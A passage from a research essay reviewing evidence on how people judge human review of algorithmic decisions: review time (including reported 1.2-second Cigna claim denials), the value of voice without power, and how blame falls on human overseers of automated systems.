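The time an officer spends on a file is easier to judge than an override rate, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often the software is wrong. Most people have some idea how long it takes to read a few pages and think about them, so a claimant who learns that an officer spent ten seconds on her file can conclude that the officer can't have read it.

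But people also have reasons to want a fast review. Someone waiting to hear about housing support may be unable to sign a lease, and even a refusal lets her appeal or look elsewhere. She may therefore welcome a quick decision while also taking it as a sign that her case got little attention.

### Waiting time and examination time

Waiting time runs from the application or complaint to the answer. Examination time is the part of it that a reviewer spends working on the case. A file might sit in a queue for three weeks before an officer approves the refusal in ten seconds. If the officer instead picks up the file the same afternoon and studies it for half an hour, the claimant gets a much longer review despite the shorter wait.

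When an office can't hire more staff, longer examinations eventually mean longer waits. Suppose an officer receives 60 claims a day and has seven hours to review them. At four minutes each, she finishes in four hours, but at 14 minutes each, she completes only 30 and the queue grows by 30 a day.

Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022), in *What's the Appeal?*, used a conjoint experiment to study how people want a lender to review an algorithm's refusal of a loan. The review processes differed in who reviewed the refusal, how the review worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a timely outcome. In a survey, they also considered human review with a chance to take part the fairest process.

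In that experiment, "how long it takes" means how long the borrower waits. Borrowers who want a quick answer might still be appalled to learn that the reviewer skipped their documents to provide one, so their preference for a quick answer isn't evidence that they would accept a rushed review.

Speed also attracts people when they choose between a human and an algorithm. In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch (2022) found that consumers preferred an algorithm in a range of scenarios, and that practical advantages such as cost, speed and accuracy strongly influenced the choice. In a summary for the Brookings Institution, *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, they report that people preferred the quicker decision-maker, although price mattered more than speed or accuracy. Speed here is a benefit to the customer, and people can choose the quicker decision-maker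 without thinking it was more careful.

### What people infer from a slow answer

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) came closer to studying examination time by describing how long a person or an algorithm took to produce a prediction. Its seven studies had 1,928 participants in total. In the first two, about 300 people each imagined having to predict students' success at a university or a company's future sales, under rules that required them to consult a colleague or an algorithm. Some predictions came "immediately" or "after only a couple of seconds", and others "after a long pause".

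Participants thought the colleague's slow predictions were more accurate than the quick ones, and they were more willing to use them. They thought the algorithm's predictions were less accurate when they were slow, and they were less willing to use them. A third study, with 486 people, found the same pattern when participants rated accuracy on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Source of the prediction | Quick | Slow |
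|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

A slow answer therefore raised people's opinion of a human prediction, by 1.5 points in this study. That figure is probably too high, because participants had just rated how much effort the colleague made, and the question about accuracy reminded them that the response was "delayed" or "quick". The first two studies, which had no such reminder, found an effect in the same direction but less than a third as large in standardised terms.

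Efendić and colleagues explain the pattern by perceived effort. Participants in the third study took a slow response as a sign of more effort from both the colleague and the algorithm. But about 80% thought predicting sales is difficult for a human, and about as many thought it is easy for an algorithm. Perceived effort was associated with higher perceived accuracy for the colleague but not for the algorithm.

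Two smaller experiments, with 100 people each, varied the difficulty directly. When only one or two useful pieces of information were available, participants thought slower predictions were more accurate, whether a human or an algorithm made them. When nine or ten were available, participants thought slower predictions were less accurate in one experiment and saw no difference in the other.

If this carries over to official decisions, people want a reviewer's time to match the difficulty of the case. A claimant whose payslips show that she qualifies may see nothing wrong with a one-minute approval. Someone with irregular earnings who has just left a violent partner would expect the reviewer to take longer. Neither would learn much about their own case from the office's average review time.

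A slow decision can also be a sign of doubt. Efendić and colleagues describe an experiment by Critcher and colleagues (2013) about two people who each found a wallet full of cash and kept it. Participants judged the one who took longer to decide as less dishonest. A claimant who learns that an officer spent an hour on her refusal might similarly conclude that the case was close. That could make the refusal easier to accept, because the officer took her seriously, or harder, because she nearly won.

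Most participants in the prediction studies saw quick and slow answers one after another, whereas a claimant usually gets a single letter. But when Efendić and colleagues looked only at the first prediction each person saw, participants still judged slow human predictions to be better than quick ones. So a claimant might distrust a ten-second review even without a longer one to compare it with.

The idea that algorithms should be instant may be fading. Washington Square News (2026), the student newspaper of New York University, reported on a newer study which suggests that people may see slower AI responses as more thoughtful. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* warns that people may therefore trust slower systems too much, even if their output is no better. The newer finding need not contradict the older result, because people may consider the tasks they give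 today's AI systems difficult. It also suggests that an office could easily mislead claimants by holding back an automated refusal for a week, since they might take the delay for deliberation.

Efendić and colleagues measured perceived accuracy and willingness to use a prediction, not fairness or perceived legitimacy. Their participants were users of the predictions, and the colleague made his own prediction instead of reviewing an algorithm's. People may think checking an answer takes less work than producing one. If so, a reviewer would lose less credit for a quick review than the colleague lost for a quick prediction. Neither Efendić and colleagues nor Lyons and colleagues, in their loan experiment, told decision subjects how many seconds or minutes a person had spent examining an algorithm's output.

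### 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna

Some real review times have become public, mostly because somebody complained about them. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), an algorithm that the American health insurer Cigna used in reviewing claims. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, ProPublica cited documents showing that Cigna's doctors had used this method to deny over 300,000 claims in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Courthouse News adds that, according to ProPublica, a single doctor denied as many as 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at the same speed.

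An average of 1.2 seconds per claim may mean that doctors signed off claims in batches, rather than glancing at each one for about a second. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that ProPublica and a law firm suing Cigna concluded from the documents that doctors must have confirmed the algorithm's decisions in bulk. A doctor who takes two minutes to sign off 100 denials together averages 1.2 seconds per claim, and she may not have opened any of them.

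Cigna disputes this account. In its motion to dismiss the lawsuit, it called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the suits are based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it.

The court has not yet ruled on the merits of the Californian lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. In the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that Cigna said physicians would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, but then denied claims in batches without evaluating each one. Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed at the end of March 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025), he also held that none of the six named plaintiffs had alleged enough to support a claim for denied benefits, but let them amend their complaint. Courthouse News reports that he dismissed three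 plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, the algorithm had never evaluated their claims.

Another plaintiff left the case on 12 August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and two remain. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by 24 August, when the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties asked the judge to let the plaintiffs file their argument for a class action by 29 October. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027. A second proposed class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

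ProPublica's report led to lawsuits, and Axios wrote in July 2023 that California's insurance department was coordinating an investigation with regulators in other states. This reaction doesn't prove that people object to very short reviews, because the public learned about the 1.2 seconds together with other things that could make people angry. Cigna had refused to pay for the treatments, and it had allegedly promised a doctor's judgement and not provided it. Axios also reported that about 80% of customers' appeals against denials succeeded, which a reader could easily take for the error rate of all denials.

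Patients who only wanted Cigna to pay for a scan would be angry about a denial however long the doctor took, and even those who wouldn't mind software making the decision could resent a false promise. To isolate the effect of time, a study would need patients who knew about the 1.2 seconds but had their claims approved, or patients who were denied after a long review. Patients whose claims Cigna approved in a second would have little reason to sue, which suggests that speed alone rarely causes this kind of anger, though it may make a denial harder to accept.

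The lawsuits are also an imperfect record of what bothered the patients. According to Axios, the law requires individual review of claims, so lawyers had good reason to stress the lack of it even if their clients cared mainly about the bill. Still, at least in their pleadings, the plaintiffs did not treat a doctor's approval as enough. They complained that doctors approved the denials without any meaningful medical review.

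### Four minutes per case in Los Angeles

Hurried review also happens without an algorithm. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, the court can grant a default judgment, which means it rules for the company without hearing a defence. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. Court staff review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in these cases each year, and theirs may be the only review a case gets.

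*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the court's research attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each case and have to verify more than a dozen legal requirements in that time. The researchers calculated this figure from the number of requests per week and the hours attorneys have for them, not by timing anyone. A case file averages about 55 pages, so four minutes allows less than five seconds per page.

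Law students trained by the research team took 14.1 minutes to apply its guidelines to a case, about three and a half times as long. Some of that difference may be skill, since an experienced attorney knows where to look. But of 188 cases where the court had granted judgment, the students found that 4% had a major defect, such as an expired time limit, that should have prevented the judgment. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before judgment.

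Worledge and colleagues attribute such errors to the heavy caseload. That is plausible, but the audit doesn't compare cases that got more time with cases that got less, so it can't show how many errors a longer review would have caught.

Their next experiment suggests that accuracy depends on more than time. They had 66 law students review cases with or without an AI assistant that checks each requirement and cites the relevant passages in the file. Students with the assistant were 25.9% faster on the average requirement and 6.0% more accurate. The gains were largest on requirements that demand a long search through the documents.

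A review can therefore become both shorter and better, so the time it takes is a poor measure of its quality. If the court's attorneys sped up as much as the students did, they would spend about three minutes on a case instead of four. They might also prevent more wrongful judgments, but a defendant who heard only that an attorney now spends three minutes on a case, with an AI system's help, could reasonably suspect that the attorney had stopped reading the file.

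## Why might people value a say that cannot change the outcome?

People seem to value a reviewer for more than the chance that she will change the outcome. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants gave some credit to an official who usually follows the algorithm, and job seekers valued an appeal about equally whether the employer's system made few mistakes or many. Psychologists have studied a similar puzzle since the 1970s. People often think a procedure is fairer if they had a say in it, or voice, even when they lost. The two main explanations for this lead to different predictions about a reviewer without power.

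### Control and standing

John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who studied legal disputes, argued that people value voice because it gives them some control. When a judge decides a case, the two sides give up control over the decision, but they can keep control over the evidence and arguments the judge hears. They want to keep it because they know things about their own case that a judge could overlook. For example, a tenant knows why her payslips look irregular, and a judge might not think to ask. On this account, voice is valuable because it makes a good outcome more likely.

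Allan Lind and Tom Tyler put more weight on people's standing in their community. People care whether the authorities regard them as full members, and they judge this partly by whether officials are honest, polite and willing to listen. Being heard can therefore matter to them even if it doesn't change the outcome.

A review of research on fairness at work by Cropanzano et al. (2001) adds a third explanation to these two, the moral virtues model, which holds that people also care about fairness because they think it is right. This explanation may matter for vignette experiments because respondents usually judge how an office treats a stranger and have no money or standing of their own at stake.

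The control account gives a fairly exact prediction. Suppose software has wrongly refused a woman's housing claim. An officer who studies every file has a 60% chance of noticing the mistake, and one who studies a random tenth of the files has a 6% chance. If she values review only for its chance of correcting the refusal, she will value the second officer's review a tenth as much as the first's, so the retained share is 0.1, and it is 0 for an officer who can't change anything.

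This makes the 36% retained share in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment less puzzling. The official in the experiment did her own analysis in "some cases". A participant who took that to mean about a third of cases, and who cared only about corrected mistakes, would have given her about a third of the credit. The 36% therefore isn't evidence that people value review without power.

On the standing account, the officer's attention matters more than her authority. These are the two accounts' predictions for three of the imaginary offices in the first section, assuming claimants know how each one works.

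| Office | Officer | Control account | Standing account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has the final say but barely looks at the files | Almost no value | Almost no value, perhaps an insult |
| B | Studies every file, has the final say, seldom finds a mistake | Valuable to people the software got wrong | Valuable to everyone |
| D | Studies every file, but her manager always follows the software | No value | Some value, if the office seems sincere |

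Neither account gives people much reason to value the officer in A once they know what she does. If a human name on the letter is enough to make a decision seem legitimate, that needs another explanation, such as people wanting a person to blame. The accounts disagree most clearly about D, where the officer pays attention but has no influence. Experiments on voice can approximate D by letting people speak when it is too late to affect the decision.

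### Speaking after the decision

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley had students work on a task for which the experimenter set a goal. One group could give their opinion of the goal before the experimenter decided on it. A second group could give it only afterwards, when it could no longer change the goal, and a third had no say.

Students who spoke before the decision thought the procedure was the fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who never spoke. Speaking without being able to change the outcome therefore produced some, but not all, of the gain in perceived fairness that came from speaking beforehand, and each account explains part of the result. Students who could speak also felt more in control, which accounted for only some of the gain in fairness.

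The students in the middle group may not have felt completely powerless. They could still have hoped to influence a later goal or the experimenter's opinion of them. A claimant who gets one letter from a housing office has less reason to hope for either.

How people react to a say without power also seems to depend on who is listening. *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* reports two laboratory experiments in which people reacted worse to giving their opinion after a decision than before it, but only when the leader was highly confident. Perhaps a confident leader who asks for opinions after deciding seems uninterested in the answers. If this applies to public offices, an office that boasts about the accuracy of its software could gain less credit for a review that changes nothing.

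In *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-Makers*, Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska measured reactions with money instead of ratings. Their 264 participants, mostly students in Cologne, worked in groups of three. Two members counted zeros on a screen, and one had to do three times as much counting as the other. The third member received a flat fee and divided 10 euros between the two workers "in a fair way". In some groups, the worker who had counted more could first tell the decision-maker what a fair division would be.

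That worker then received another 5 euros and could give any part of it to the decision-maker. Before learning how the 10 euros had been divided, he stated what he would give for each of 21 possible divisions. Workers who had been able to speak gave 90% more on average than those who had not, and they gave more even for divisions that were bad for them. It made no difference whether they could only name a figure or could also write a message of up to 800 characters.

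Making these gifts meant giving something up, and the gifts covered bad outcomes too, so they are a closer measure of perceived legitimacy than a fairness rating made before anyone has lost. But only 88 people made them, and an exploratory analysis suggested that women accounted for most of the effect. The workers could also have influenced the decision, because the decision-maker heard them in time to act on what they said. A worker who imagined a bad division was imagining that his argument had failed. People may value a real chance to change the outcome even when they don't succeed. The experiment is therefore better evidence about office B, where claimants have such a chance, than about office D, where they don't.

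People may value a say that cannot change the outcome partly because it makes them feel appreciated. In the two studies in *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003), participants appraised their own written assignment, and the researchers promised them different degrees of influence on its evaluation. Those who felt that their voice was appreciated judged the result and the procedure to be more just. This fits the standing account, but participants reported how appreciated they felt without the researchers assigning it, so people who already thought the procedure was fair may have felt more appreciated for that reason.

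### A very small amount of control

Other experiments let people change an algorithm's output themselves. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to forecast American high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or a statistical model's, and they knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

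In the first experiment, with 288 people in a university laboratory, 32% chose the model when they couldn't alter its forecasts, and 76% chose it when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. The second experiment, with 816 people recruited online, varied how far people could move the forecasts.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
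| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

With 10 percentiles as full control, the retained share for 2 percentiles is

(68 − 47) / (71 − 47) = 21 / 24 ≈ 0.88

If the appeal of control were proportional to its size, people with a fifth of the control should have shown about a fifth of the gain, and about 52% of them would have chosen the model. The three groups who could adjust the forecasts did not differ significantly, but a real difference between people allowed to adjust by 2 percentiles and those allowed 10 could have gone undetected. By a rough calculation from the group sizes, that difference could be as large as 12 percentage points, half of the whole gain.

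Adjusting forecasts by up to 2 percentiles can improve them only slightly when they are off by 17.5 on average. A participant who moved every forecast by the full amount in the right direction would have cut the average error to 15.5 at best. She would have earned no more for it, because the bonus was 20 cents for any average error between 15 and 20. Participants are unlikely to have missed the limit, since they had to type out a sentence stating it. Those who chose the model moved its forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average, less than the 2 allowed.

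Participants may not have worked out how little an adjustment of 2 percentiles could do, so this result may not show that people value control for its own sake. Each participant learned about only one limit and could not compare 2 percentiles with 10. Dietvorst and colleagues also tested no adjustment smaller than 2 percentiles, so nobody in the experiment had a control that did nothing. They note that fewer people might choose the model if they could adjust it by only 1 percentile.

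A third experiment, with 818 people, measured satisfaction. In a first round of forecasts, participants either had to accept the model's figures or could adjust them. Those who could adjust were clearly more satisfied with the process, and those limited to changes of 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those with complete freedom. Participants who could adjust were not significantly more confident that the process had performed well, so their extra satisfaction doesn't seem to have come mainly from expecting better forecasts. Boredom may explain some of the difference, because participants who couldn't adjust could only look at the model's figures.

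People who had been given some control were also more willing to give it up. For the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts chose to use the model unaltered, compared with 12% of those who had not. But the group without control had made no forecasts in the first round, so they had not yet seen how badly they might do.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) repeated the forecasting task with a different choice. They asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, whether they wanted an estimate from an algorithm or from another person, and told them that both were equally accurate on average. Participants who could not change the estimate chose the algorithm 66% of the time. The share was 7 percentage points higher among those who could adjust the estimate as much as they liked.

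Those 7 points measure how much more control helps an algorithm than it helps a human. They don't measure how much people value control, because participants in the second group could adjust the other person's estimates too. Dietvorst and colleagues found no such difference. Letting people adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who preferred an algorithm's forecasts to their own from 46% to 69%, and the share who preferred another person's from 21% to 41%. The Zurich result could differ because people faced a different choice, or because the effect is small and depends on the sample. Either way, people seem to want some control over any forecast they know to be imperfect, whether it comes from a machine or a person.

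Being able to adjust the estimates did not make the Zurich participants more accurate. Those who could adjust changed 63% of the estimates, and their average error was 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 in the group that couldn't. They were also slightly less likely to change an estimate when it was badly wrong than when it was nearly right. Yet they were more confident in the forecasts they submitted, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41. Participants did not learn how accurate they were until the end, so they may have valued the control because they believed it helped.

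People can value an opportunity to act even if they don't use it. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, the chance to speak predicted how fair participants thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. Similarly, a right of appeal might make a procedure seem fairer to a claimant who never uses it. An officer's power to reverse a refusal might even do the same, although the claimant would be relying on the officer to use it.

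### When an empty say backfires

In a 1977 experiment by Robert Folger, ten-year-old boys worked for a reward that a "manager" of the same age then divided. When the division was unequal, boys who could tell the manager what they wanted were more satisfied than boys who could not. But Folger's work also led to the idea of a frustration effect, in which people who state their case expect it to count and, if repeatedly disappointed, may end up angrier than people who were never asked.

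Some of the evidence on such disappointment comes from experiments with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Kleine and colleagues describe a study by Ong and colleagues (2012) in which some responders could first tell the proposer what they thought. These responders held out for more money than responders who had no voice. Others could tell only the experimenter, who had no influence on the offer, and they were willing to accept less.

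Voice therefore made people easier to satisfy when it was powerless and harder to satisfy when it might have worked. The control account predicts the reverse, but the result makes sense if people are disappointed only when they had reason to hope. An office that admits in advance that its reviewer can't change the result would at least avoid raising hopes, though the claimant might wonder why it has a reviewer. The evidence from this game is mixed, however. In an experiment by Rankin (2003), responders who could send requests rejected more offers overall but were less likely to reject an offer of any given size.

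Managers can also raise employees' hopes by inviting opinions they don't intend to consider, which organisational psychologists call pseudo voice. Researchers surveyed 137 employees of a Dutch healthcare institution about how much say they had, whether their manager took their views into account and how often they spoke up. Employees with more say spoke up more, but this link was weaker among those who thought their manager disregarded their views. Employees who spoke up less also reported more conflict in their teams.

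This better supports the view that pseudo voice does little good than the researchers' conclusion that it does harm. Having a say was significantly linked to less conflict, through speaking up, only where employees rated their manager's disregard at about 2.5 or less on a seven-point scale. That fits a retained share that falls towards 0, but doesn't show that it falls below 0. The average rating for disregard was only 2.08, so few employees can have experienced much pseudo voice. Employees were also surveyed only once, so the study can't rule out that conflict in a team makes people keep quiet.

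The researchers put the same questions to 14 of the institution's managers, who rated their own disregard at 2.50, a little higher than employees did. With so few managers this is weak evidence, but some employees may have been content with a say that counted for less than they thought. The researchers expected this contentment to fade, because employees who are asked repeatedly eventually notice that nothing happens. Similarly, a person who applies for housing support once can't tell whether the officer ever changes anything, but someone who renews a claim every six months, or an adviser who helps hundreds of claimants, might find out.

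Research on citizen panels gives clearer evidence that a say with no effect can be worse than none. In these panels, randomly selected people learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations, which governments can usually ignore. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, asked 3,102 people in Belgium to read about a panel on transport policy whose recommendations the government adopted in full, in part or not at all. Other respondents read that the government had decided the same issue without a panel. Everyone then judged the government, the process and the outcome, and these judgments together measured political support.

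Support tended to be higher with a panel than without one if the government adopted all the panel's recommendations, and lower if it adopted none. If full adoption counts as the equivalent of full review, the retained share for an ignored panel is therefore negative.

The standing account can explain both results. A government that sets up a panel seems to care what citizens think, and one that then ignores the panel seems insincere or disrespectful. But an account that allows for either a gain or a loss is hard to refute unless it also specifies when to expect each. Another explanation is that respondents who read about the ignored panel learned that a group of well-informed citizens had wanted a different policy, which gave them more reason to think the policy was a mistake than respondents who read about a decision without a panel.

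Governments seldom ignore a panel completely. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite figures on 55 panels from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Governments carried out all the recommendations from about four in ten panels, some from five in ten and none from one in ten.

Some powerless reviewers are more like an ignored panel than others. If the officer in D recommends granting a claim and her manager refuses it anyway, she is in the panel's position, and a claimant who finds out may well be angrier than if no officer had reviewed the claim. If she agrees with the software, her manager has no advice to reject. The officer in A almost never disagrees with the software, so the Belgian result is weak evidence of how people react to her.

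The decision-maker's interests probably matter too. Kleine and colleagues found that voice helped even after bad outcomes when the decision-maker had nothing to gain, and they contrast this with studies in which the decision-maker kept whatever the other person didn't get. An insurer that saves money by denying a claim is more like the decision-maker in those studies, while a court ruling on a debt is more like the one with nothing to gain. People might therefore resent the same empty review more from an insurer than from a court, but no experiment has compared the two.

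### One's own say and a stranger's review

In most of these experiments, people spoke or acted for themselves. A claimant whose file routinely goes to an officer may say nothing and never learn the officer's name. She gets less of the respect that comes from being heard, so a review that cannot change the outcome could benefit her less than a say that cannot change it. She has also put less effort and hope into the review, so she may have less reason to feel cheated.

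Participants in the forecasting experiments were in the officer's position, not the claimant's, because they could change the algorithm's output. The forecasts were about students, and nobody asked whether those students would think a forecast was fairer because a stranger could move it by 2 percentiles. The students might reasonably prefer that the stranger had no such power, since it made the forecasts worse in Zurich. A claimant may want the officer to have some control for quite different reasons than the officer does.

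Sele and Chugunova did ask one question that concerns decision subjects more directly, which was how often humans should monitor algorithms that make important decisions about people. On a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), participants answered 75 on average, and over 30% chose 100. They were more at ease with technology than most people, so the general public may want even more monitoring. But participants weren't told how well or how often the monitor would intervene, so they could imagine an effective one.

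The Belgian respondents were more like claimants than the forecasters were, because they were judging somebody else's say. They may have seen the panel as speaking for them, because its members were ordinary citizens chosen at random. A housing officer, by contrast, works for the organisation that wants to refuse the claim. Thibaut and Walker's theory allows for voice through another person, such as a lawyer, but a lawyer, unlike the officer, takes the client's side.

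The research on voice applies best when the claimant can respond to a decision herself, as Britain's new rules allow. If an office collects her comments and never acts on them, she is in much the same position as the students who spoke after the experimenter had set the goal. They thought this was fairer than not speaking, but they knew from the start that the goal would not change. She would have more reason to be disappointed, because the law says she can contest the result.

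In the loan study by Yurrita and colleagues, letting the rejected applicant object and add information raised perceived procedural fairness about as much as having a new human decide. A say and a human reviewer can therefore add about the same perceived fairness when either could reverse the rejection. It is still unknown whether both effects would shrink by the same amount if neither could reverse it.

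## Do people hold reviewers responsible for decisions they could not really change?

The officer in office A has the final say but barely looks at the files, so a claimant gets almost no attention from her and almost no chance of a better outcome. Her name on the letter could still matter, because the claimant can see who answers for the refusal. If people accept decisions more readily when they can hold somebody to account, a signature might raise perceived legitimacy even if the signer had little discretion.

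For this to work, people would have to hold the officer responsible even when they know how little she could do, and her responsibility would have to make the refusal seem more legitimate. Most of the research is about whether people hold someone responsible. If they do so only to the extent that the person had control, a claimant who learns that the officer couldn't have changed the result will stop holding her responsible for it.

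Whether the officer deserves blame depends partly on why she had little control. The officer in D can't grant a claim, whatever she thinks of it, but the officer in A can, so people who blame the officer in A for not opening the file aren't necessarily wrong about how much control she had. Blaming her is harder to justify if her caseload leaves her only 20 seconds per claim.

### The nearest human

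According to Elish (2019) in *Moral Crumple Zones*, blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

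In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's automatic braking was switched off. The local police chief nevertheless said early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The machine's operators could tell that it had malfunctioned only when patients complained of pain. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The case suggests that people may excuse an operator who obviously lacked control.

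These cases show that operators are sometimes blamed for failures with many causes, but not how often this happens, because Elish chose them to illustrate the idea. The operators at Three Mile Island also made mistakes, as she acknowledges, so they deserved some of the blame. To test whether blame depends on control, researchers need to keep the accident the same and vary what the human could do.

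### Drivers, backups and passengers

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments conducted in the United States between 2016 and 2019. Participants read about a car that kills a pedestrian. In some versions, one driver steers while a second monitors and can take over, and each driver may be a human or a machine. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was from 0 to 100 and, in the first three experiments, how much each had caused the death. The researchers combined the two ratings.

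The second experiment, with 779 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, covers the widest range of human control. The table shows the average ratings when the car stays on course instead of swerving to save the pedestrian, taken from an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018).

| The human's role | Blame on the human | Blame on the car or its maker |
|---|---|---|
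| Drives alone | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| Drives, with the machine as backup | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Backup to the machine | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Passenger who cannot intervene | 32.6 | 75.6 |

A human backup does very little of the driving, but participants blamed her almost as much as someone who drives alone. Calculated in the same way as the retained share, she keeps (70.2 − 32.6) / (75.7 − 32.6), or about 87%, of the difference in blame between a sole driver and a passenger. Blame fell sharply only when the human could not intervene, so it depended mainly on whether she could have acted. Similarly, the American job seekers cared mainly about whether a human decides.

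Even the passenger got a rating of 32.6. People may hold humans somewhat responsible for events they can't affect, or some participants may have avoided the bottom of the scale. The second explanation would also fit the slightly higher rating, 36.3, that the car or its maker got when a human was the only driver.

The officer in A resembles the human backup because she could have stepped in and didn't. People who hold her responsible would be judging her as these participants judged the backup, and they wouldn't be mistaken about her control. The officer in D is harder to compare with anyone in these stories. In another version of the car story, a human drives safely until the machine overrides her and swerves into the pedestrian. Her rating was only 24.0, which suggests that people mostly excuse a human whom a machine overrules. But she had also done nothing wrong, which may explain the low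 rating just as well as her lack of control does. No version includes a human whose mistake couldn't have affected the result, such as an officer without authority who agrees with a wrongful refusal.

These experiments also qualify Elish's metaphor. In the first one, with 786 people, the machine in the car got less blame when its backup was human (57.2) than when its backup was a second machine (about 68), but the human didn't take on extra blame. A human backup who failed to correct a machine got a blame rating of 72.7, about the same as one who failed to correct another human (74.0).

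In all five experiments, people blamed the human more than the machine when both failed, but the gap varied widely.

| Experiment | Participants | Extra blame on the human (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786, Mechanical Turk | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 of the 779, Mechanical Turk | 17.5 |
| 3, choice between killing one person and five | 389 of the 973, Mechanical Turk | 3.6 |
| 4, story presented as a news article | 375, Mechanical Turk | 10.7 |
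| 5, same article | 2,000, nationally representative | 2.6 |

For experiments 2 and 3, the table counts only participants who read about a human and a machine sharing control. Awad and colleagues describe the last experiment as a replication. Its gap in blame is statistically significant (p = .003) but only a quarter the size of the gap in experiment 4, which used the same materials two months earlier. Americans in general seem to blame the human and the machine almost equally, while people on Mechanical Turk blame the human clearly more. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach recruited from Mechanical Turk too, as did Waldman and Martin, so their effects might be larger or smaller in a representative sample.

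### Drivers who could hardly have reacted

A backup driver who is watching the road can prevent a crash, but after an hour of supervising a reliable machine, she may not react in time, even with her hands near the wheel. In an online experiment published in 2022, researchers tested whether people take this into account. They told 250 people about a partially automated car that drives well for a long time, then suddenly signals the driver to take over, and crashes when she fails to do so. Depending on the version, the driver was paying attention or had been distracted for seconds or minutes by the car's entertainment system or her own wandering thoughts.

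Participants rated a distracted driver's awareness of the situation about 31 points lower out of 100, and they thought less aware drivers were less able to avoid the crash. But they held distracted drivers more responsible, by about 10 points (99% interval 0.3 to 21.5), and the driver's perceived ability to avoid the crash made no significant difference to her responsibility. The estimates allow for a weak link at most, because even at the top of the 99% interval, a driver who seemed 50 points more able to avoid the crash would get less than 12 extra points of responsibility. Participants also did not shift responsibility to the car or its manufacturer when the driver was less able to react.

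Distraction can reduce a driver's control, but it can also be her own fault, which would make it reasonable to blame her more. People usually still blame a driver who crashes because he was too drunk to steer. Fault is a weaker explanation for the driver whose mind wandered, since people rarely choose to daydream. Yet participants held her about as responsible as the driver using the entertainment system, though with only 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Many participants commented that the driver had accepted the duty to supervise when she chose to buy or drive such a car.

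An officer with 20 seconds per file also cannot do what her role requires, so claimants might blame her even if they know about her caseload. But her employer set that caseload. The experiment did not include a closer comparison, such as a driver whose employer makes her supervise the car for ten hours without a break.

### What reviewers feel responsible for

The overseers' own sense of responsibility can differ from the blame that others put on them. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each emergency, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving each participant six, four, two or one to choose from. The drone crashed in the last emergency whatever they chose,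 and they then rated their own responsibility for the crash from 1 to 7.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. The effect was large. A rough calculation from the reported test suggests that the number of options accounts for about 35% of the variation in how participants ranked on this question. As with the backup drivers, responsibility did not rise steadily with control.

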